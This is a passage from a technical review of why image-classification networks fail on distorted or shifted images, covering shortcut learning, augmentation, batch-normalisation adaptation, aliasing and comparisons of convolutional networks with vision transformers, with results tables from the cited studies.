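Some shortcuts are harder to see than grass. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry the coarse layout of light and dark, and narrow, high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Removing the high frequencies blurs the image.

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) applied two filters to the small pictures of CIFAR-10. One removed the high frequencies, and the other removed a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of all frequencies. The researchers judged that the objects remained easy to recognise. They then trained a 200-layer convolutional network on each version of the dataset and tested it on all of them. The table gives error rates in per cent.

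| Training pictures | Tested on originals | Tested without high frequencies | Tested without random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Without high frequencies | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Without random frequencies | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on the originals made more than four times as many errors once the fine detail was gone. The network trained without fine detail lost hardly any accuracy when tested on the original pictures, getting 6.4% of them wrong. Coarse detail is therefore enough to classify these pictures almost as well, but a network that has fine detail available during training comes to depend on it. A 92-layer network gave similar results, so extra depth did not help.

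Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. Their last experiment makes this less certain, because a network trained on all three versions did well on all of them. They argue that this network had probably learned only a superficial tolerance of the filters, but the error rates alone can't show whether they are right.

Fine detail is also informative in larger photographs. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of networks trained on strongly filtered ImageNet photographs. Networks reached more than 50% accuracy from high frequencies that people could hardly see without enhancement, and more than 30% from images that looked like blobs of colour. These results show that the filtered images contain useful information, but not whether an ordinary network uses it.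 Yin and colleagues therefore also added single wave patterns to unfiltered photographs, and found that an ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks can be fooled by tiny changes because they rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

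average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed small change δ to every image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0.

Suppose a feature f(x) averages 0.2 for cats (y = +1) and −0.2 for dogs (y = −1), so y · f(x) averages 0.2. If an invisible change to the image can move the feature by 0.5 in either direction, an attacker can lower this average to −0.3. The feature helps classify ordinary images but points to the wrong class after an attack. Ilyas and colleagues call this a non-robust feature.

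They tested whether such features exist in real photographs with a relabelling experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, such as a dog, they picked a class at random, such as cat.
3. They changed the image very slightly so that the network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still looked like the same dog.
4. They labelled the changed image "cat".
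5. They trained a new network on these changed images only.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unchanged images with correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the new training labels would look wrong and unrelated to the pictures. Yet the second network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. The second network would not have learned to do this from meaningless quirks of the first, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

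The small changes might also add traces of something visible, such as a faint cat's ear. Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by giving every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs might become "cat". Visible dog-like features then predicted "cat" during training, and relying on them led to wrong answers on the ordinary test images. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet.

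Some successful attacks work differently. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

The relabelling experiment shows that networks can classify photographs using cues people don't notice, but it involves attacks rather than ordinary distortions. In the 2021 comparison of 52 models, the strongest training against attacks lowered average accuracy on altered images. If non-robust features were also the main reason networks fail on distorted images, such training should have made them much more robust to distortion in general.

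### Why training favours simple cues

The coarse-detail results raise the question of why a network comes to depend on a fragile cue when several cues predict the label about equally well. We can't tell the reason from i.i.d. scores. One proposed reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this by joining two pictures into one. Every image in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. Yet when trained on the joined images, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and two other convolutional networks relied entirely on the digits. Randomly swapping the vehicles between images had no effect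 on the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits made the outputs useless for telling the classes apart.

In a more surprising experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue less reliable than the complex ones. They gave small fully connected networks lists of numbers instead of pictures. For one number in each list, a single threshold separated the classes in 90% of examples, and the classes were mixed in the other 10%. A rule based on this number is right for the 90% and for half of the mixed examples, or 95% in total. Each of the other numbers predicted the class perfectly, but a rule based on one of them needs six thresholds because the two classes alternated across seven bands.

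The networks scored about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple number. Without that number, the same networks learned to use the bands and scored 100%. So they had learned the simple rule even though it lowered their i.i.d. score. This could explain why a network might rely on the background even when the animal is a better cue.

Geirhos and colleagues point to the standard loss function as another possible cause. Once a simple cue gives the right answer with high confidence, the loss is close to zero, so learning anything else would barely reduce it.

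The strength of simplicity bias in ordinary photographs is much less clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because researchers have no general definition of a feature. A handwritten digit is obviously simpler than a truck, but it is harder to say whether grass is simpler than a cow. Results on ImageNet images with random backgrounds suggest that the effect is weaker in photographs. A network that relied only on backgrounds would have scored close to 11% on those images, but the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet still scored 76.3%.

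### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training can also leave the choice of cue partly to chance. In the cow and seal example, suppose the background and the animal each predict the label correctly 95% of the time. A network that uses only the background and one that uses only the animal would both score 95% on i.i.d. test images, but on random backgrounds the first would score 50% and the second 95%.

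D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with similar i.i.d. scores. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model must use the shortcut to get the best i.i.d. score. An example of such a conflict is a set of skin lesion photographs in which some show ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, in which case a model that ignores them can't get the best score on those photographs. That model would still be better for new patients, whose lesions nobody has marked yet.

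Underspecification should make copies of a network differ, whereas a structural conflict should affect them all in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained copies that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Whether the data were ordinary photographs, medical images, text or health records, copies with nearly equal i.i.d. scores differed in how well they handled particular changes to the data.

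Such differences hardly appear in ImageNet-V2 scores, probably because most shortcuts still work on its photographs. Copies that use different shortcuts would score differently only on images where one of those shortcuts fails.

If underspecification leaves the choice of cue mostly arbitrary, separately trained networks should often learn different shortcuts, but if simplicity bias leads training to favour simple cues, they should mostly learn the same ones. Networks with different designs tend to fail on the same images, which fits simplicity bias better, although there are clearly random differences between copies of a network too.

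### Does the account predict which changes do harm?

By definition, a shortcut works on images drawn from the same distribution as the training data and fails on other images. Almost any network that scores well on ImageNet and badly on altered images therefore uses shortcuts, whatever the alteration. To explain a failure, researchers also need to name the cue, measure how much the network relies on it, and predict which alterations will lower its accuracy.

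A network can score well by using backgrounds that go with a class only in its dataset. If a network relies on backgrounds, a random background should lower its accuracy more than another background from the right class does, and Xiao and colleagues found this. Training with random backgrounds should then remove most of the difference, and it did.

The claim that networks rely on fine detail can be tested with distortions. Blur removes fine detail, so a network trained without it should lose little accuracy when an image is blurred. Yin and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with a filter that removed high frequencies from every input, and another with a filter that removed only the very lowest frequencies. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of a standard network.

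| Test pictures | Standard | No high frequencies | No lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

The prediction is very accurate for blur. With Gaussian blur, the standard network loses 24 points, while the network without high frequencies loses only 3. Reliance on fine detail therefore seems to explain most of the loss.

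Reliance on high frequencies explains much less of the loss to noise. Shot noise lowers the standard network's accuracy by 29 points and that of the network without high frequencies by 18. Some loss remains partly because noise affects coarse detail too, so the filter can't remove all of it. Noise also fits the idea of a shortcut less well, because strong noise disturbs every cue in the picture, including the object's shape, while a new background or a blur removes a particular cue. People cope with strong noise much better than networks do, and knowing which cues a network prefers does not explain how.

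Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog, which mainly changes low frequencies. The network became more stable when they added low-frequency waves to images, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog unexpectedly fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that low frequencies carry so much of a natural image that a network can't easily learn to ignore them. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

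ImageNet-V2 is another difficult case because backgrounds, textures and fine detail should predict its labels about as well as they do in ImageNet. Yet networks lost accuracy on it, while people lost almost none. The new set may have more photographs in which these cues are weak. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well the cues predict labels in both sets, rather than infer it from the networks' mistakes.

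### Shortcuts in current models

Researchers still find it hard to tell which shortcuts a model uses. Many methods for removing them need a label for the suspected cue in each image, such as whether a waterbird is on water or on land. Such labels are expensive, and nobody can label a cue they haven't noticed. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead looks for images of different classes that a model puts in the same class. If the model classifies both a waterbird and a landbird as "waterbird", whatever their internal representations share may be a shortcut. The method then retrains the model's last layer so that this shared part no longer supports the answer. Nobody has to name the cue, but the method does not predict failures, because it starts from images that the model has already misclassified.

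Recognition in new places also remains a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) is a model designed to recognise animals in regions it was not trained on, and its tests include the photographs that Beery and colleagues collected. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as semantic distance (how unrelated things are in meaning) increases. Its controls are cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or noisy backgrounds, which help to separate the effect of losing a helpful background from the harm a misleading one does.

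In the broadest recent comparison, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Choi and colleagues tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training more than 100,000 models. In some pairs they planted a shortcut. For example, every square in the training images was red and every ellipse was yellow, while the test images included all combinations of shape and colour. In other pairs, the test images had colours or styles missing from training, or several such changes at once.

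Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the rest, even when their designers had aimed at only one. This suggests that different failures share some causes, since a method designed to remove one shortcut should do little for failures that come from others. In the ImageNet results of Taori and colleagues, by contrast, robustness to artificial distortions did little to predict robustness to new photographs. The difference may come from the test sets, since Jeon and colleagues created most of their shifts by choosing different images from the same collection.

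Without any further training, models such as CLIP and the vision-language model LLaVA did well on simple images, even after a shift, but much worse on complex real ones. The planted shortcuts can't explain this gap, because these models never trained on the images that contained them. They may have learned other shortcuts from the web, or the real images may be harder for them.

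## Does training on distorted images protect against new distortions?

Training on distorted images gives only partial protection against new distortions. A convolutional network becomes very good at handling the distortions it trains on. It often improves on others that look similar or damage the same kind of detail, but gains little against the rest. Lack of exposure to distortions therefore explains some of the brittleness, although networks seem to need much more specific experience than people do. Even without retraining, recomputing some averages inside a network on distorted images recovers about a third of the accuracy it loses on ImageNet-C.

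### Training on one distortion, two or eight

In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained many copies of ResNet-50 besides the one that was trained on salt-and-pepper noise and failed on uniform noise. Each started from random weights and learned the 16 everyday categories from about a fifth of ImageNet's training images. They used nine kinds of image: colour, greyscale, low-contrast, blurred, reduced to fine detail, rotated, and with phase, salt-and-pepper or uniform noise.

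Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. The standard architecture and training method can therefore cope with strong noise. These networks also gave varied answers and no longer called almost every noisy picture a bottle.

Training on one distortion hardly helped the networks with others. Their accuracy rose slightly on a few other distortions and fell on some. On both uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, every network that had not trained on that type of noise scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing.

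Other networks trained on equal shares of uniform noise and one other distortion. They did better on a few distortions they had not trained on, but they had also trained for 200 passes through the images instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with 200 passes, so longer training may explain most of the gain.

The last two networks each trained on eight of the nine kinds of image, leaving out one type of noise. They reached high accuracy on all eight, but only about 11% to 14% on the noise they hadn't trained on. A network that trained on that noise scored above 70%. If networks failed only because they lacked general experience with distorted images, training on eight kinds should have helped much more.

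*Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar pattern for VGG-16 networks first trained on clean photographs. A network further trained on noisy images did well on noise but not on blur, and the reverse was true after training on blurry images. The paper proposes combining several networks, each specialized in one distortion, but this only covers distortions that someone has anticipated.

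Dodge and Karam trained networks further on distorted images, but the networks still did worse than people at the strongest distortion levels. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on distorted images did better than people. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Dodge and Karam had only 200 clean training images to distort, while Geirhos and colleagues had roughly 250,000.

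### Noise at the right strength

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training on noise can help with other distortions too. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The table compares this network with others, with results given in per cent. The AugMix method mixes several altered copies of each image.

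| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | All 15 distortions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by almost five points on blur, weather and digital distortions, none of which the network had trained on. These figures also imply that average accuracy on the three kinds of noise rose from about 27% to 59%. One of the three is impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. If the network had failed completely on impulse noise, its accuracy on the other two would have to average 88%, well above its accuracy on clean images. So training on Gaussian noise must have given it at least some ability to handle impulse noise.

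Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to much stronger noise. The widest uniform noise in Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 study had a standard deviation of about 0.52, close to that of the noise Rusak and colleagues used. But Geirhos and colleagues first reduced the pictures' contrast to 30%, so their strongest noise was more than three times as strong relative to the picture. Their noisy test pictures had the same low contrast. A network could fail on those pictures and still have some protection against the milder noise in ImageNet-C.

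The benefit does not extend to every distortion. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites earlier findings that training on Gaussian noise lowers accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast. Training on adversarial examples did more harm in the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, where a ResNet-50 trained this way scored only 29.1% on ImageNet-C.

### Mixing many mild changes

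Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, trained networks on a wide variety of mild changes instead of one strong distortion. Their method makes three altered copies of a picture x. Each copy, A(x), B(x) or C(x), goes through one to three random operations, such as rotation, shifting or a reduction in the number of colour levels. The method then blends the copies with the original:

mixed picture = m · x + (1 − m) · [w₁ · A(x) + w₂ · B(x) + w₃ · C(x)].

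The weights are random, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. Blending keeps the result recognisable even when one copy has changed a lot. For every training picture, the network also processes two different mixtures, and an extra term in the loss penalises it for giving them different class probabilities from the original:

loss = −ln p(correct class) + λ · JS(p, p′, p″).

Here p, p′ and p″ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three sets of probabilities are the same and increases as they become more different.

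AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on clean images also fell slightly. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, most of the benefit came from the variety of the changes. Random operations alone cut a network's error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing the altered copies lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, contrast and brightness. Going by figures from Rusak and colleagues, AugMix still raised accuracy on noise from about 27% to 40%. This gain doesn't prove that AugMix protects against new distortions, because the remaining operations may produce effects similar to the ones left out. For example, several shifted copies of a picture laid over each other look much like motion blur.

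### Augmentations help most against similar distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this similarity. An augmentation is any change that researchers make to training images to add variety. To compare augmentations with distortions, they used a network that had trained on CIFAR-10 without any special augmentation. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for picture x. The effect of a change t is then

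f(t) = average over pictures of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

Two changes are similar if they move the network's internal representation in a similar direction by a similar amount. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 altered versions from each augmentation method and found the one closest to the average effect of a distortion:

minimal sample distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over the sampled augmentations a.

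Here c stands for random instances of the distortion. Suppose a blur moves a two-number representation by (4, 0) on average, and three sampled augmentations move it by (4, 1), (−4, 0) and (0, 6). Their distances from the blur's average shift are 1, 8 and about 7.2, so the minimal sample distance is 1.

The measure uses the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, accuracy on impulse noise stayed high until almost none of the training images contained it.

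They then trained networks with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 distortions, the rank correlation between error and the distortion's distance from the training images was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on closer distortions. Horizontal shifts helped with motion blur, for example, and an operation that inverts bright pixels helped with impulse noise. Distance predicted error poorly for changes in brightness.

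If similarity matters this much, a method's success on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other distortions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new distortions and chose the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the distortions' strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on the new set (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced these error rates. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, AutoAugment uses combinations of operations that a search program selected, and DeepAugment alters pictures by changing a network's internal representation of them.

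| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new distortions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new distortions, so these are probably not harder in general.

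The exact figures depend on which ten distortions are in the set. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would do almost no better than ordinary training, though AugMix would still lower the error rate by about three points. The measure of similarity is also imperfect. One of the new distortions adds scattered dark pixels, much as impulse noise adds bright ones. The measure rated it as dissimilar, yet every method helped against it. Because the measure uses a network's features, it can rate two kinds of noise as dissimilar even when they look alike to people.

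*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared many augmentation methods on ImageNet-C, distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and other tests. Every method with some chance of producing pictures close to the original beat ordinary training overall. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), augmentation remains one of the main approaches to making networks robust to altered images.

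### Blur training and human vision

Most ImageNet photographs are sharp, but much of what people see is blurred, because only the centre of the retina resolves fine detail. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) tested whether this difference makes networks brittle. They trained three versions of each of eight convolutional networks. The first was trained only on sharp pictures. The weak-blur version used 69% sharp pictures and mostly slight blur in the rest, a mix based on measurements of how out of focus objects are during everyday tasks. The strong-blur version used equal shares of sharp pictures and each of four levels of blur, up to a standard deviation of 8 pixels.

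Training on blurred images significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 distortions (the 15 standard ones in ImageNet-C and four extra). Training with strong blur helped with every kind of pixel noise, but not with reduced contrast, fog, frost or snow.

Blur training may help with noise because it makes a network rely on coarse detail, which helped against both blur and noise in the filtering experiment of Yin and colleagues. Jang and Tong also found that the filters of blur-trained networks responded most to coarser patterns. This explanation is more likely than similarity between the two distortions, since blur removes fine detail and noise adds it. Relying on coarse detail would also explain why blur training doesn't help with fog, which mainly affects coarse detail.

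In Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 study, by contrast, a network trained on blurred pictures performed near chance on noisy ones. The study used blur of up to 40 pixels and tested the network on faint pictures with noise, and these conditions may have hidden a smaller benefit.

Blur-trained networks also became more like people. On the 17 datasets from the 2021 comparison, their mistakes were more consistent with human mistakes. With strong blur, their shape bias rose to over 60%. They also predicted human brain responses better, especially in early visual areas. In monkey recordings, they predicted responses better in two early visual areas but not in the later areas that respond to whole objects.

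It is less clear that training on blurred images teaches networks to recognise shapes. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images produced human-like tolerance of blur, but improved recognition of global shape only slightly or not at all. Starting with blurred images and moving on to sharp ones, somewhat as a baby's eyesight develops, brought little benefit. However, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training modelled on human visual development.

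Noise training can also make networks more like people. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that noise-trained networks could predict how much noise people could tolerate in individual pictures.

*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) compared several kinds of training. The researchers showed people 800 pictures that began with extreme blur or noise and gradually became clearer, and recorded when each person recognised the object. Twenty people took part in each condition. The researchers then tested, in a similar way, versions of AlexNet and VGG-19 trained on sharp pictures, blur, noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain.

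Training on blur protected most broadly, against both blur and noise. Training on noise helped a lot with noise and a little with blur, and produced the closest match to people's thresholds. Training on weather effects helped much less. Parde and colleagues think this is because those effects were milder, since networks trained on mild noise were also much less robust.

Rusak and colleagues blamed the poor transfer in 2018 on noise that was too strong, but they also found that noise weaker than their best setting gave less protection. Their findings and the result above both fit a middle range of noise, strong enough to make a network change the cues it uses but weak enough to leave useful cues in the picture. AlexNet and VGG-19 are old networks, so the best range for newer ones may differ.

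These experiments show that training on blurred or noisy images can make a network more human-like, but they don't show that people became robust in the same way.

### Recomputing a network's averages

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, improved networks without training them on distortions at all. Their method uses batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the numbers passed between layers on a standard scale. For each map of responses, it replaces every value z with

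(z − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the map's values and σ is their standard deviation. After training, a network normally keeps using the μ and σ of its training images. But fog or noise changes the typical responses, so the old values no longer put them on the scale that later layers expect.

Schneider and colleagues estimated new values from n distorted images, which need no labels, and combined them with the old ones:

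μ = [N · μ(training) + n · μ(distorted)] / (N + n).

The variances, σ², were combined in the same way as the means. N sets how many images the training values count as. If a feature map's mean is 2.0 on training images and 0.8 on 32 foggy ones, an N of 16 gives a combined mean of (16 · 2.0 + 32 · 0.8) / 48 = 1.2. The network's learned weights stay the same.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C before and after this adjustment. The networks in the last column used at least 4,096 images with the same distortion at the same strength.

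| Training | No adjustment | 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 45.2 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

The adjustment helped an ordinary ResNet-50 slightly more than noise training did in Rusak and colleagues' experiments. Adjusting to even a single image lowered the network's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. The method also improved networks already trained on altered images, so the two approaches fix partly different problems. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed nearly the same method and also found it effective.

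The gain shows that an ordinary network still extracts useful information from many of the distorted images it misclassifies. Part of the failure comes later, when the network processes that information on the wrong scale. Mummadi and colleagues got a similar result, but their method needed labelled images.

Adjusting for changed means and variances recovers 11.5 of the roughly 37 points that ResNet-50 loses on distorted images, or 31%. This supports a weaker claim than Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that these changes explain most of the loss. The adjustment may recover a larger share of the avoidable loss, because some of the images may be too distorted for anyone to recognise.

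Batch normalisation doesn't cause the problem. Two versions of ResNet-50 without it had mean corruption errors of about 72, better than the unadjusted network's 76.7 but much worse than the adjusted network's 62.2. A network without batch normalisation may still have the same mismatch, but there is no simple place to correct it.

The method works only if the images share a distortion. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the distortions and strengths of ImageNet-C, the method raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, because no single mean suits both fog and noise. A roadside camera could use the method in fog, but a website that receives unrelated photographs would gain little. On unedited images, accuracy rose by about four points on ImageNet-R and two on ObjectNet, but it did not rise on ImageNet-V2 and stayed below 1% on ImageNet-A.

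Schneider and colleagues infer from the results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A that the network's learned features are the main problem there. They may be right, but their argument is weakened by the adjustment's failure on the mixed images, since it had worked well on the same distortions one at a time. ObjectNet's photographs also differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, so a small gain there can't show whether the features or the scaling is at fault.

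## Is the convolutional architecture at fault?

Convolution itself seems to cause only a small part of the brittleness. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy drops by about 37 percentage points on the distorted images of ImageNet-C. Modern training reduces the drop to about 30 points, and a better design that is still fully convolutional reduces it to about 20. The drop for a vision transformer of similar size is about 23 points.

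Researchers had good reason to suspect the architecture, because training changes a network's weights but not its structure. A 3 × 3 filter covers only neighbouring pixels, so the early layers can detect fur but not the outline of a dog. Striding and pooling also discard most of the positions in each feature map. If these design choices limit what a network can learn, better training images can't fully solve the problem.

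### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

A filter's responses move with the picture, a property called shift equivariance, but striding and pooling break it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a row of eight numbers:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs keeps the larger number of each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts one place to the left and the first number moves to the end, the pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The next layer then receives a constant signal instead of an alternating one, although the pattern has only moved.

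Max-pooling consists of two steps. The first takes the larger number of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second keeps every other value. Only the second step breaks shift equivariance, and it does so through aliasing. When a signal changes too quickly for the spacing of the samples, the samples show a false, slower pattern, which is also why wheels can seem to turn backwards in films.

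The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Zhang put a blur between the two steps, replacing each value with a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (1/4 each). The row becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every other value now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, depending on the shift. The two results differ by at most 0.25, instead of 1. The remedy also works for striding, where the network applies the filter at every position, blurs the result, and then samples it.

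The table shows the effect of the strongest of Zhang's three blurs on ResNet-50, in per cent. Consistency is how often the network assigns the same class to two randomly shifted copies of an image.

| Measure | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 39.4 | 41.9 |

Blurring removes information, so the gain in clean accuracy was a surprise. ResNet-101, which has about twice as many layers as ResNet-50, was only 0.6 points more consistent, so the blur improved consistency more than doubling the depth did. But the accuracy loss on distorted images shrank only from 36.7 points to 35.2, or by about 4%.

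*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that Zhang's blur reduces aliasing but doesn't remove it, and proposes a provably shift-equivariant pooling method. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021), blurring always made networks more stable on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it made a network without subsampling much less stable.

A network can also learn some stability from shifted training images. In Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, training on such images raised the consistency of a VGG network from 88.1% to 96.6%, and adding a blur raised it to as much as 98.8%. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of one blur, accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The loss function rewards only correct answers, so it did not directly favor keeping the blur.

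Aliasing also occurs in vision transformers, because they sample the image when they cut it into patches. The one that Michaeli and Soudry tested lost 11 points under worst-case shifts until they redesigned it.

### The first comparisons with vision transformers

A convolutional filter combines neighbouring positions, using weights that stay the same for every image. A vision transformer instead uses self-attention, which combines all the patches of an image:

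output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), with the sum running over all patches j.

Here v(j) is a list of numbers computed from patch j. The weight a(i, j) sets how much patch j contributes to the output for patch i, and the network computes it from the contents of both patches.

Early results suggested that transformers were much more robust. *Vision Transformers Are Robust Learners* reports that a transformer scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the score of a convolutional network with similar pre-training. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Li and Unterthiner, 2021) also compared transformers with ResNets. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) objected that such studies often compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights with a transformer that had 86 million, and that the two kinds of network had been trained differently.

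Bai and colleagues therefore compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights. They trained both models only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the images. The transformer's training recipe used a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and stronger alterations to the training pictures, such as blending two pictures or pasting part of one into another. They also searched for the best mix of the two recipes for ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The published ImageNet-C scores appear to be plain error rates, not errors relative to AlexNet's, so they have been converted to accuracy.

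| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 42.1 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 44.4 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best mix | 75.7 | 6.3 | 47.7 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 52.0 | 13.0 |

Better training closed more than half of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C, but DeiT-S stayed ahead on all three shifts. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not transfer the advantage. Bai and colleagues concluded that self-attention was the main reason for DeiT-S's advantage.

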